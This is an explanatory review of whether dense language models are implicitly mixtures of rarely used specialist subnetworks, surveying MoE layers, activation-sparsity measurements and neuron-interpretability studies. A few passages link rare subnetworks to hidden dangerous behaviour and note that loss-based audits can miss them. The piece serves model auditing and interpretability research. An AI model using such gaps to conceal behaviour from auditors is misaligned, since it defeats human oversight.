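# Whether dense neural networks are implicitly mixtures of rarely used specialist subnetworks

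## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information between positions in the text, and feedforward layers work on each position separately. In a dense transformer, every weight takes part in the computation for every token, whatever the text is about. Training is usually dense too, which *DEMIX Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) uses to mean that all the parameters are adjusted to fit all the data.

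Yet most of that computation may make little difference to the output on any one token. Some researchers have concluded that a trained dense network is in effect a collection of specialist subnetworks, each of which matters only on certain inputs. A subnetwork is any subset of the network's neurons, weights or weight components, considered as a unit. If these researchers are right, a network could contain subnetworks that are inactive on ordinary text and affect the output on only one input in a million, which is why the question interests people who search models for hidden dangerous behaviour. But the claim combines several statements that can be true or false separately, so each needs its own evidence.

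### Feedforward layers and neurons

Most of the argument concerns feedforward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters according to Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*. Such a layer receives a vector $x$, the network's current representation of one token, and computes a sum over its $n$ hidden units:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(w_i\cdot x)\,u_i$$

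A neuron is one of these hidden units, together with its incoming weights $w_i$ and its outgoing weights $u_i$. The layer takes the dot product $w_i \cdot x$, applies an activation function $\sigma$, multiplies $u_i$ by the result, and adds this to the output. In many older transformers $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, so a neuron contributes exactly zero when $w_i \cdot x$ is negative.

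Newer models mostly use gated neurons. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several designs, among them SwiGLU, which *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists as the choice of the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Swish}(w_i\cdot x)\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i,\qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

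Each neuron now has two sets of incoming weights. The product $v_i\cdot x$ can be positive or negative, and the Swish term scales it. Swish is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, close to zero when $z$ is strongly negative, and dips to about −0.28 in between, so a SwiGLU neuron almost never outputs exactly zero. Researchers can measure sparsity in a ReLU network by counting zeros, but with SwiGLU they have to choose a threshold below which a contribution counts as nothing, and the sparsity they report depends on that choice. Neuron counts aren't directly comparable either, because a gated neuron has three weight vectors instead of two. Shazeer therefore cut the number of neurons by a third (from 3,072 to 2,048) to keep the layer the same size.

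### The mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feedforward network with many separate ones, the experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. A small component called the router makes the choice. In the version that Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, describe, the router stores one vector $r_e$ for each expert $e$ and turns the products $r_e\cdot x$ into scores that add up to one:

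$$s_e(x)=\frac{\exp(r_e\cdot x)}{\sum_{e'}\exp(r_{e'}\cdot x)}$$

It keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores, the set $T_K(x)$, and skips the others. This is top-k choice. Some designs add shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router does and which Dai and colleagues intend for knowledge that all kinds of text need. The layer's output is then

$$\mathrm{MoE}(x)=\sum_{e\,\in\,\mathrm{shared}}\mathrm{FFN}_e(x)+\sum_{e\,\in\,T_K(x)}s_e(x)\,\mathrm{FFN}_e(x)$$

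Each $\mathrm{FFN}_e$ is a sum over neurons, so the whole MoE layer is too. Unlike a dense layer, it groups its neurons into fixed blocks, and the router switches whole blocks on and off. A dense layer would be an implicit mixture if its neurons switched on and off in blocks without a router.

### From designed experts to experts found afterwards

Designed mixtures came first. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed a system in which several small networks each learn their own share of the training cases, and a gating network, the ancestor of the router, decides which of them to use. The system aimed to reduce interference, which slows learning when one network learns several subtasks, because weight changes that help with one subtask disturb the others.

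Using separate experts did not solve this problem by itself, because the result also depends on the error that training minimises. Let $y$ be the desired output, $o_i$ the output of expert $i$, and $p_i$ the weight the gating network gives it. Earlier systems minimised the error of the blended output, $\|y-\sum_i p_i o_i\|^2$. Each expert then has to cancel the error left by the others, so training tends to end with many experts being used for each case. Jacobs and colleagues instead minimised $\sum_i p_i\|y-o_i\|^2$ (in practice, a logarithmic variant of it). This requires each expert to produce the whole answer alone, so training tends to settle on one expert per case. They tested this on recordings of four vowels, with four or eight experts available, and in every run all but two or three experts ended up with a gating weight of practically zero.

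A dense feedforward layer adds up its neurons' outputs and learns from the error of the sum, which is the blended rule. If the 1991 argument carries over to single neurons, it gives a reason to expect that dense training won't produce separate specialists, which makes the later claim more surprising than it may look.

The later claim grew out of work on ReLU networks. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) pointed out in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that these networks produce activations of exactly zero, so each input activates its own subset of neurons. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) described such networks in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* as "models of models" that switch between subnetworks. For transformers, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) concluded in *MoEfication* that feedforward layers are "naturally mixtures of experts", and Boix-Adsera (2025) hypothesised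 in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* that a sparse MoE layer can closely approximate a dense one.

### The sense in which it is trivially true

One version of the claim holds for every ReLU network and needs no experiment. For a fixed set of active neurons, a layer's output is the sum of $(w_i\cdot x)\,u_i$ over those neurons, which is a linear function of $x$. When $x$ changes enough to switch a neuron on or off, a different linear function applies. The same reasoning applies layer by layer, so the entire feedforward network is piecewise linear, with the on/off pattern acting as the router. Glorot and colleagues describe such a network as "an exponential number of linear models that share parameters".

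This settles very little, because by the same paper's estimate about half the hidden units output zero straight after random initialisation, so a network that has learned nothing is just as much a mixture in this sense. The linear maps also share nearly everything. Two patterns that differ in one neuron give maps that differ by a single term, which is too little to make them separate specialists. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) attributes the very large number of pieces to networks re-using and recombining features from one layer to the next, which is nearly the opposite of keeping them separate. And a SwiGLU network is not piecewise linear, so by this definition alone, current models stopped being mixtures when the activation function changed.

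Structure that training creates in the on/off patterns of neurons could count as evidence. Srivastava and colleagues looked for it in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For each of 10,000 test images, they recorded which of the 1,000 neurons in the last hidden layer were active, but not how strongly. When plotted in two dimensions, these bit strings formed ten clusters, one per digit, whereas the same layer showed no visible structure before training. A nearest-neighbour classifier that used only the bit strings made 158 errors, against 161 for the network's own output. Which neurons fire therefore depends on what the image shows, but this doesn't establish that the neurons divide into groups. Even in a layer without groups, similar images would produce similar bit strings as long as small changes in the input flip only a few neurons.

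### Five conditions

All the conditions below depend on what it means for a part of the network to "matter" on an input. The usual test is ablation, which means removing the part, or setting its activity to zero, and seeing how the output changes. Measuring activity alone is a poor substitute, because later layers can cancel what a strongly firing neuron adds. Ablation also has weaknesses. If two neurons do the same job, removing just one of them changes nothing. If a neuron always outputs the same value, zeroing it disturbs the output on every input even though the neuron carries no information, so some experimenters replace a neuron's activity with its average instead. It also helps to run the test in both directions, removing a group of neurons to see what breaks and then removing everything else to see what still works.

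Let $S(x)$ be the smallest set of parts that keeps the output on $x$ within a fixed tolerance when the rest are ablated. Finding this minimum is infeasible in a large network, so people rank neurons by the size of their contribution and keep the highest-ranked ones.

*Sparse use* means that $S(x)$ is a small share of the network on a typical input. Anyone testing for it should report both that share and the tolerance.

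*Conditional use* means that $S(x)$ changes from input to input. If it didn't, one could permanently delete the unused parts. In *A Theoretical View on Sparsely Activated Networks*, Baykal, Dikkala and colleagues distinguish static sparsity, where the working subnetwork is always the same, from data-dependent sparsity, which they model as a mask (a list of which units to keep and which to zero) that depends on $x$. The natural measurement is the overlap between $S(x)$ and $S(x')$ for pairs of inputs. For ReLU networks, *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021) defines an overlap measure by counting the paths from input to output that are active on both inputs.

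*Grouping* means that the same parts repeatedly matter together and depend little on parts outside the group. One can test the first part of this definition by comparing, for neurons $i$ and $j$, the probability that $j$ matters given that $i$ does with the overall probability that $j$ matters. The base rate is needed because two neurons that each fire on 80% of inputs will often fire together by chance. The test also needs a random baseline, because clustering algorithms return clusters even when none exist. Independence from parts outside the group needs a separate test, because neurons that always fire together can still rely on input from all over the layer below. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) distinguishes structural modularity, where the weights between clusters are weak, from usage-based modularity, where each input uses a particular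 module but the weights are unconstrained.

*Specialisation* means that a group serves a describable class of inputs or function. In *Emergent Modularity*, Zhang and colleagues measured this by how well each neuron's activity predicts the answers to 576 yes-or-no questions, such as which of two senses a word has in a sentence, averaged over the neurons in a group. The description must not be based on the group's own activity, because every group would then count as specialised in the inputs on which it is active. If a group is specialised, ablating it should worsen the network's performance on the described class and have little effect on other inputs.

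*Rarity* means that a group matters on only a very small fraction of inputs. The other four do not imply it. In an MoE layer without shared experts, the average expert runs on $K/N$ of the tokens, where $N$ is the number of experts. With 16 experts and two per token, that is 12.5%. Dai and colleagues also add a penalty during training that discourages the router from neglecting any expert. So a network built explicitly from experts may contain no rarely used ones. Rarity is also hard to measure. A method records which parts the network uses on a sample of inputs, called calibration data, and a group that matters on one input in a million will probably not matter on any input in a sample of a hundred thousand.

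A dense network that meets all five conditions is a mixture of rarely used specialists.

### A layer with 1,000 neurons

Grouping is the easiest of the five to assume without noticing, as a small example shows. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, exactly 50 are active on each input, and every active neuron matters. In a *block layer*, the neurons form 20 fixed blocks of 50, and each input uses one block, with all blocks used equally often. In a *free layer*, any 50 neurons can be active, and all of the roughly $10^{85}$ possible sets are equally likely.

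Only the block layer is a mixture of subnetworks, although the two layers have much in common. Both have 5% of their neurons active on any input, both use neurons conditionally, and in both, two random inputs share 2.5 active neurons on average. In the block layer the inputs share all 50 one time in 20 and otherwise none, while in the free layer they usually share a few. When a neuron in the block layer fires, every other neuron in its block fires too, and no neuron outside it does. When a neuron in the free layer fires, each other neuron fires with probability 49/999, or about 0.05, which is no more than its base rate.

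Ablation also distinguishes the two layers. Deleting one block from the block layer removes all the active neurons for 5% of inputs and leaves the rest unaffected. Deleting any 50 neurons from the free layer removes at least one active neuron for about 93% of inputs, but the average loss across all inputs is only 2.5 of 50 active neurons.

A mixture can also have a huge number of possible active sets, so that number alone doesn't disqualify the free layer. If the 1,000 neurons are split into 100 blocks of ten and any five blocks can fire at a time, sparsity is still 5% and there are about 75 million possible sets, but neurons in the same block always fire together. Dai and colleagues deliberately split experts to get more combinations. Dividing each of 16 experts into four and running eight of the pieces instead of two whole experts raises the number of combinations from 120 to about 4.4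 billion. But if the blocks are split down to single neurons, the result is the free layer again. Any layer is a mixture of single-neuron experts, so the claim is meaningful only for larger groups.

### Who asserts what

*MoEfication* comes nearest to the full claim. Zhang and colleagues assert sparse and conditional use, build their experts from neurons that are often active together, and report that some experts work on most inputs while others are "seldom used" and may serve specific domains or tasks. By "seldom" they mean on less than 10% of inputs, a threshold far above one in a million. The later *Emergent Modularity* tests specialisation and grouping separately. Boix-Adsera asserts sparse and conditional use of a layer's computation, but the experts are new ones trained to imitate the layer, so the hypothesis does not require the layer's own neurons to form groups. Srivastava and colleagues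 assert conditional use and a loose kind of specialisation, in which similar inputs activate similar subnetworks. Rarity in the strong sense that matters for hidden behaviour is not the main thesis of any of these papers.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, is a related claim about agents. It describes a trained agent's values as many "shards", influences on its decisions that past reinforcement has built up and that particular contexts activate. One shard might affect decisions when food is nearby, another when a friend is watching. This resembles conditional use and specialisation, at the level of decisions. The theory does not specify which neurons are involved, and a shard could be spread thinly over the whole network. Finding separate groups of neurons would make the theory more plausible, but failing to find them would not refute it.

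### Superposition

Researchers who study neural networks' inner workings use "superposition" to mean storing more features or computations than there are neurons, by letting them share neurons. This is possible because a feature can be a direction in the space of activations and doesn't need its own neuron. In high dimensions, a great many directions are almost perpendicular. Boix-Adsera notes that the overlap of two random directions in $d$ dimensions is on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is under 2% for $d=4{,}096$.

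Suppose one neuron takes part in 100 features, each present in one input out of 10,000. The neuron is then active on about 1% of inputs, which looks only moderately rare, and ablating it damages all 100 features a little. Each feature may be a rare specialist even though no neuron is one and no group of neurons serves only one feature, so a search for specialist blocks of neurons would find none. One response is to look for the specialists among components of the weights, as parameter decomposition does.

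Superposition also makes sparsity harder to interpret. Features can share neurons without much interference only if they seldom occur together. A network that packs its features this way will therefore show sparse and conditional use, just as a network of separate specialists would. Researchers cannot distinguish the two by counting active neurons.

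## How many neurons matter on each input

The simplest test for sparse use is to count the neurons with outputs above zero on each token. Removing a ReLU neuron whose output is zero changes nothing, so this count is an upper limit on the number of neurons that matter on that token. The early evidence consists of such counts on models that are now several years old.

### Counting zeros in ReLU transformers

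*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) counted active neurons in T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 neurons in each feedforward layer. Before training, about half the neurons were active on any token. After training, an average of 2.7% were active in each layer, or about 83 neurons, and 12% were active in the densest layer. Vision transformers showed the same pattern, and so did T5 on text held back from training.

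The active neurons change from token to token, as conditional use requires. Li and colleagues checked this by recording how often each neuron in T5's first layer fired over 409,600 tokens. A few fired on about half the tokens, 93.5% fired on fewer than one in ten, and every neuron fired at least once. The 2.7% average therefore doesn't come from the same few neurons always firing while the rest never do.

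In the same paper, Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on a dataset whose labels they had replaced at random. Every layer still ended up with fewer than 10% of its neurons active. Sparsity also appeared when they kept drawing new random images and labels during training, which left nothing to learn or even memorise. They suspect that the training process itself causes sparsity, and show for a simplified model that the first training steps push activations down. Since a network can become sparse even when its inputs have no classes to specialise in, sparsity in a language model isn't evidence of specialists.

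In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran a similar count on the OPT models, which also use ReLU and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never fired on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. These layers were all in the first half of the network, and the second half had practically no such "dead" neurons. T5's first layer had no dead neurons on a sample about fifty times smaller. A larger sample can only reduce the number of dead neurons, so sample size doesn't explain the difference between the models.

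A silent neuron may be unable to fire at all, or it may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. Voita and colleagues note both possibilities but don't decide between them. The difference is crucial when searching for rarely used parts, but the count only limits how often a silent neuron could fire. If the 20 million tokens were independent draws, a neuron that never fired on them would, with 95% confidence, fire on fewer than about one token in seven million. This bound applies only to the kind of text sampled.

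Among the neurons that did fire, Voita and colleagues found clear specialists. They called a neuron a token detector if it fired at least 95% of the time that one of a few tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firing. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, each usually covering variants of one word, such as "weather", "Weather" and the same forms with a space in front. Over 80% of them pushed the network's representation away from the token they detected, apparently removing the current word so that the representation could hold a prediction of the next. Token detectors are easy to describe, and each fires only about as often as its tokens appear.

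If only a few neurons matter on each input, a model can save computation by skipping the rest. *Deja Vu*, a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues, called this pattern contextual sparsity. Methods that exploit it train a small predictor to guess which neurons matter for each token. They work well only if the skipped neurons are dispensable, which is harder to establish in the gated models that have replaced ReLU networks.

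### What a gated model can do without

Gated neurons almost never output exactly zero, so the experimenter has to remove the weak ones and see whether the model still works. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, did this with a rule they call top-p. For each token and layer, take the vector $a$ of neuron activations, sort the entries by absolute size, and keep the largest until they add up to a fraction $p$ of the total:

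$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\mathrm{kept}}|a_i|\;\ge\;p\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_i|$$

The rest become zero. If five neurons have activations of size 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, then $p=0.8$ keeps the first two, and the sparsity is 60%. Szatkowski and colleagues lowered $p$ step by step, using the same value in every layer, and measured accuracy on nine sets of test questions. They define *critical sparsity* as the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy.

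The table gives their results for the Gemma 3 models, which are dense. The neuron counts follow from the number and width of the layers.

| Gemma 3 model | Feedforward neurons | Critical sparsity | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 180,000 | 50.2% | 89,000 |
| 4B | 348,000 | 58.6% | 144,000 |
| 12B | 737,000 | 69.5% | 225,000 |
| 27B | 1,333,000 | 74.1% | 345,000 |

Critical sparsity generally rises with model size in other families too, though less regularly. In Llama 3 it rises from 44% at 1 billion parameters to 52% at 8 billion. In Qwen2.5 it is 71% at 3 billion parameters, 61% at 7 billion and 66% at 32 billion. Post-training also matters, since the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B has a critical sparsity of 84%.

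The ReLU figure of about 3% active does not apply to modern dense models of moderate size, which need roughly a quarter to a half of their neurons on each token by this test. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on sparsity, because a rule fitted to each layer might remove more. Top-p also ranks neurons by activation alone, ignoring the length of each neuron's outgoing vector $u_i$, which also affects its contribution. The rule may therefore keep some neurons that matter less than others it removes.

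Critical sparsity also varies by task. The clearest example is LLaDA-8B, a language model that produces text by filling in blanks over many steps rather than from left to right. It tolerated 83% sparsity on questions about everyday physical situations but only 51% on WinoGrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. Models tend to tolerate more sparsity on easier tasks, though not consistently. Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that a threshold or predictor fitted on one sample of text may fail on another. The same caution applies to using calibration data to decide which neurons to remove.

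Their test is better evidence that few neurons matter for each token than that different tokens rely on different neurons. It selects neurons separately for each token, but accuracy alone cannot show how much the selections differ. Some of the 26% that Gemma 3 27B keeps could be the same neurons for every token.

### A smaller share but a larger number

In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported a much lower figure in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and is the average of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to that token.

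This model is a mixture of experts, and the 92.2% refers to neurons inside the experts that its router has already chosen for the token. The experiment kept 320 of the chosen experts' 4,096 neurons and left the shared expert untouched. The result shows that the chosen experts are themselves used sparsely, but not that a dense network could run on 8% of its neurons. Szatkowski and colleagues had already found that experts in an earlier Qwen MoE model reached sparsity levels comparable to those of dense models.

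inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong later that month, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, 17 of them dense. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and asked what share of its neurons each model had to keep. For Goodfire's own model, counting the shared expert raised the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together, so that weak neurons in the shared expert could go as well, brought it down to 12%.

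In the dense Gemma 3 family, the necessary share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The 21.5% is close to the 26% found for Gemma 3 27B under the accuracy test, which is reassuring because the tests use different tolerances. But the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The total number of neurons grew 36-fold while the necessary share fell to 0.57 of its former value, so the number needed grew about 20-fold ($36\times0.57$). The number needed also rose in the other dense families, from 31,000 to 187,000 in Qwen3, from 45,000 to 105,000 in OLMo and from 121,000 to 170,000 in Granite. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022 when they widened T5 without changing anything else.

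Which of the two numbers matters depends on the version of the mixture claim. If a larger network just had more specialists of the same size, and used the same number of them on each token, the number of neurons needed would stay at 14,000 and the share would fall 36-fold, to about 1%. If every part grew in proportion, the share would stay at 37.9%. The measured share of 21.5% is much nearer to proportional growth. This doesn't refute the mixture claim, since a larger model may use more specialists on each token. The larger model's loss also starts lower, so a limit of 2.9% allows a smaller absolute increase. Still, the falling share alone is a misleading guide to how selective large models are.

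### How rarely a single neuron matters

These percentages also limit how rare the average neuron can be. Let $f_i$ be the fraction of tokens on which neuron $i$ matters, and $S(x)$ the set of neurons that matter on token $x$. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{|S(x)|}{n}\right]$$

because both sides count the same pairs of neurons and tokens. If Gemma 3 27B needs 21.5% of its neurons on an average token, its average neuron is needed on 21.5% of tokens, or more than one in five. Rare neurons can exist in such a network only if others make up for them. If half its neurons were hardly ever needed, the other half would have to be needed on 43% of tokens.

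The averages therefore give little information about the rarest neurons, and researchers have published few full distributions. In T5's first layer, 99% of neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens, while the rarest fired on about 0.001%, or about four of the 409,600 tokens. OPT's dead neurons may fire far less often than that. Tigges and colleagues found that a typical neuron in their MoE model has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which is 6% of cases. By the identity above, 6% fits well with the 7.8% of neurons they needed to keep. The 6% figure fits less well with dense Gemma, where the loss depends on a broader range of activations.

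Rare events also barely affect average loss, so a tolerance based on it can miss them. If a model has a loss of 2, a 2.9% rise is 0.058. Suppose that removing the weak neurons cuts the probability of the right token from near certainty to one in a billion, but only on one token in a million. The loss on that token rises by about 21, which raises the average by about 0.00002, nearly 3,000 times less than the permitted rise. The neurons that an experimenter can remove while raising the loss by only 2.9% may therefore include some that are essential to a rare behaviour.

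The choice of text causes a similar problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire that the company's conclusions depend on which documents it tested. testingthewaters suggested trying other inputs, including gibberish, malicious prompts written to get round a model's safety training, and "glitch tokens", which set off erratic behaviour. A neuron that looked weak or dead might matter on such inputs.

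### Whether a neuron has one job

How often a neuron matters is a separate question from what it does. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) restates the standard view that neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that each contributes to several features of the computation, and which ones depends on the context. If so, few single neurons could be specialists. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers challenged this view.

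Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published in October, counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". It estimates that about 90% of the poles in the dense model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. According to the essay, many apparent mixtures are related meanings that grew out of one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

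Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the 90% figure depends on the chosen thresholds, especially for weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to steam engines and sea voyages in general. Whether this counts as one job is partly subjective. This question matters more in dense models if they need a fifth or more of their neurons on each token, because many of those neurons will be well below their peak activation, where the descriptions fit less well.

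Tigges and colleagues grouped the cases in which a neuron fires by mechanism rather than meaning. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and called each group of cases with similar connections a "mode". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether it would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by ablating the neuron. Some neurons were truly polysemantic. The study also describes a neuron for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes, so a rare function can share a neuron with a common one.

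*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the network's representation instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look like a mixture of computer security and theology, but its output is the same in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

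This explains how both sides can point to real examples. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, describes a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and another that responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose. These descriptions are of inputs, so each neuron could still have a single output that is useful in all those contexts. But if many neurons are like the "John" neuron, they specialise in a function that many topics share. They would then meet the specialisation condition, but each would be less likely to belong to one topic's subnetwork.

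Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues on theoretical grounds that feedforward neurons should be fairly free of superposition, because the representation passed from layer to layer needs compression much more than they do, and superposition in both places would create too much interference. If that is right, superposition is less of an obstacle to finding specialists than it seemed.

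A finding by inneratom-ai gives another reason for caution in applying results from MoE models to dense ones. Neurons inside experts look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens the router sends them. In two MoE models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from how the tokens were sorted. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it is given. Cammarata, however, reports roughly similar results for dense and MoE models.

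### Why a specialist neuron is not a specialist subnetwork

Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, a dense network might not be a mixture of specialist subnetworks, because a neuron computes very little by itself. For example, a neuron that fires on mentions of the Titanic depends on earlier layers to detect the mention and on later layers to use that information.

Neurons that work together on one sentence may also work in different combinations on the next. A sentence about when the Titanic sank might use the Titanic neuron, one for dates, one for the past tense and one for ships. A sentence about the French Revolution would use the date neuron again but not the Titanic neuron. Each neuron has one describable job, but together they don't form a fixed block. This corresponds to the free layer in the 1,000-neuron example, with a describable job for every neuron. Having one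 clear job may even make neurons easier to recombine, since each is useful in many combinations.

For the facts they examined, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The model recalls a fact by combining several interpretable parts, which it may also use to recall other facts.

Small sets of neurons can nevertheless account for particular predictions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits, the sets of parts that cause a given behaviour, and found that those built from neurons are as sparse as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders are separate networks trained to break activations into simpler components. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors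 in Language Models* (2026) searched directly for recurring groups of neurons and tested them both by removing the group and by removing the other neurons. In one case, six neurons plus four "always on" neurons largely preserved a prediction when the researchers removed all other feedforward computation in the same six layers. The median KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, was 0.053.

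Ten neurons is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands needed in the loss tests, but those tests remove weak neurons from every feedforward layer and require the model to predict well on all kinds of text. The community test covers only chosen predictions and leaves the attention layers and all the other feedforward layers intact. Ten neurons are enough only when the rest of the network supplies their inputs and uses their outputs, so the result doesn't show that they form a self-contained subnetwork. Many prompts also remained unexplained, perhaps because the computation behind them isn't sparse in neurons at all.

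### From single tokens to whole documents

All these percentages describe single tokens, and a neuron that is idle on one token may be needed on the next. If a neuron fires on a fraction $f$ of tokens, independently each time, the probability that it fires at least once in a passage of $T$ tokens is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

In T5's first layer, 99% of neurons fire on more than 1% of tokens. Such a neuron has a more than 99% chance of firing at least once in a 512-token passage. Although only a small part of the layer is active on a typical token, a single passage would therefore use nearly all of it, leaving almost no unused neurons to delete.

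Tokens in real text are not independent. A passage about chemistry repeats words and ideas, so the same neurons fire repeatedly and the total number of distinct neurons used grows more slowly than the formula implies. Szatkowski and colleagues cite earlier work on ordinary language models in which the set of active neurons stayed relatively stable after the prompt. They found much less stability in LLaDA, where the overlap between the current active set and the one at the first step declined quickly as the model filled in a passage. Even neighbouring steps overlapped too little for the model to reuse the same set, except perhaps in the earliest layers.

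A specialist subnetwork for chemistry should stay inactive through whole documents on other subjects, but per-token sparsity is no evidence that it does. To find one, researchers would have to compare the sets of neurons used over entire documents, with a threshold that ignores stray activity. Even the rarest neurons are active in a larger share of passages than of tokens. If the T5 neuron that fired on 0.001% of tokens did so at scattered points, it would be active in about one 512-token passage in 200.

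## Replacing dense layers with explicit mixtures

If a dense layer is already an implicit mixture of experts, researchers should be able to replace it with an explicit mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer with little loss in performance. They have tried this either by training a new MoE layer to imitate the dense layer's outputs or by grouping the dense layer's own neurons into experts and adding a router.

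### When a sparse mixture can imitate a dense layer

Boix-Adsera chose imitation, and began by proving when it is possible. The answer depends on the inputs. Take a mixture with $N$ experts of $h$ neurons each, in which the router picks $K$ experts per input and gives them equal weight. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, so that each of the $d$ coordinates of $x$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance $1/d$. Then there are positive constants $c$ and $c'$, the same for every $d$, such that

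$$Kh<\tfrac{d}{2}\ \text{ and }\ N^K\le e^{cd}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathrm{MoE}(x)-x\|^2>c'$$

A mixture with fewer than $d/2$ active neurons cannot approximate even the identity function, which returns its input, unless it has an enormous number of possible expert combinations. The average of $\|x\|^2$ is 1, so the error remains a fixed fraction of the signal however large $d$ is.

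The proof divides the input space into regions, one for each set of experts the router can pick. Within a region the mixture is an ordinary network with $Kh$ neurons, so its output depends on at most $Kh$ directions of $x$ and ignores at least half of the input directions. The ignored directions matter unless the inputs in that region vary in only a few directions, and regions that thin are too small for $e^{cd}$ of them to cover most of a Gaussian distribution.

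Real activations are not Gaussian. Work on sparse autoencoders suggests that each one is roughly a combination of a few directions from a large fixed dictionary, and the second theorem takes this as its assumption. Suppose that $\|x\|\le 1$ and that every $x$ is a combination of at most $K$ of the $N$ directions $v_1,\dots,v_N$. Suppose also that these directions are nearly perpendicular, so that projecting a vector onto any $K$ of them separately and adding the results gives its joint projection with a relative error of at most $\gamma$. Then for any linear map $A$ there is a mixture of $N$ one-neuron experts, with $K$ active per input, for which

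$$\|\mathrm{MoE}(x)-Ax\|\le\gamma\,\|A\|$$

where $\|A\|$ is the most that $A$ can stretch a vector. The construction gives each dictionary direction its own expert. With $\hat v_i$ scaled to length 1, expert $i$ computes $K(\hat v_i\cdot x)\,A\hat v_i$, and the router picks the experts whose directions make up $x$. Boix-Adsera expects $\gamma$ to shrink like $1/\sqrt d$, and extends the result to polynomials in which the dictionary directions interact in simple ways.

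In the simplest example, the dictionary consists of the $d$ standard basis vectors $e_1,\dots,e_d$, and each input is one of them. To copy the input $e_3$, the router picks expert 3, a single neuron that computes $(e_3\cdot x)\,e_3=e_3$. A dense layer needs at least $d$ neurons, because its outputs must cover $d$ independent directions and each neuron supplies only one. With $d=1{,}000$, the mixture uses one neuron per input, while the dense layer uses at least 1,000.

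This example supports the mixture claim less than it appears to. The dense layer has 1,000 ReLU neurons, with $w_i=u_i=e_i$. On the input $e_3$, neuron 3 outputs 1 and the others output 0. The mixture only skips the neurons that output 0, so it saves exactly as much computation as we would predict by counting active neurons. Each expert is also a single neuron, which is the trivial case of a mixture.

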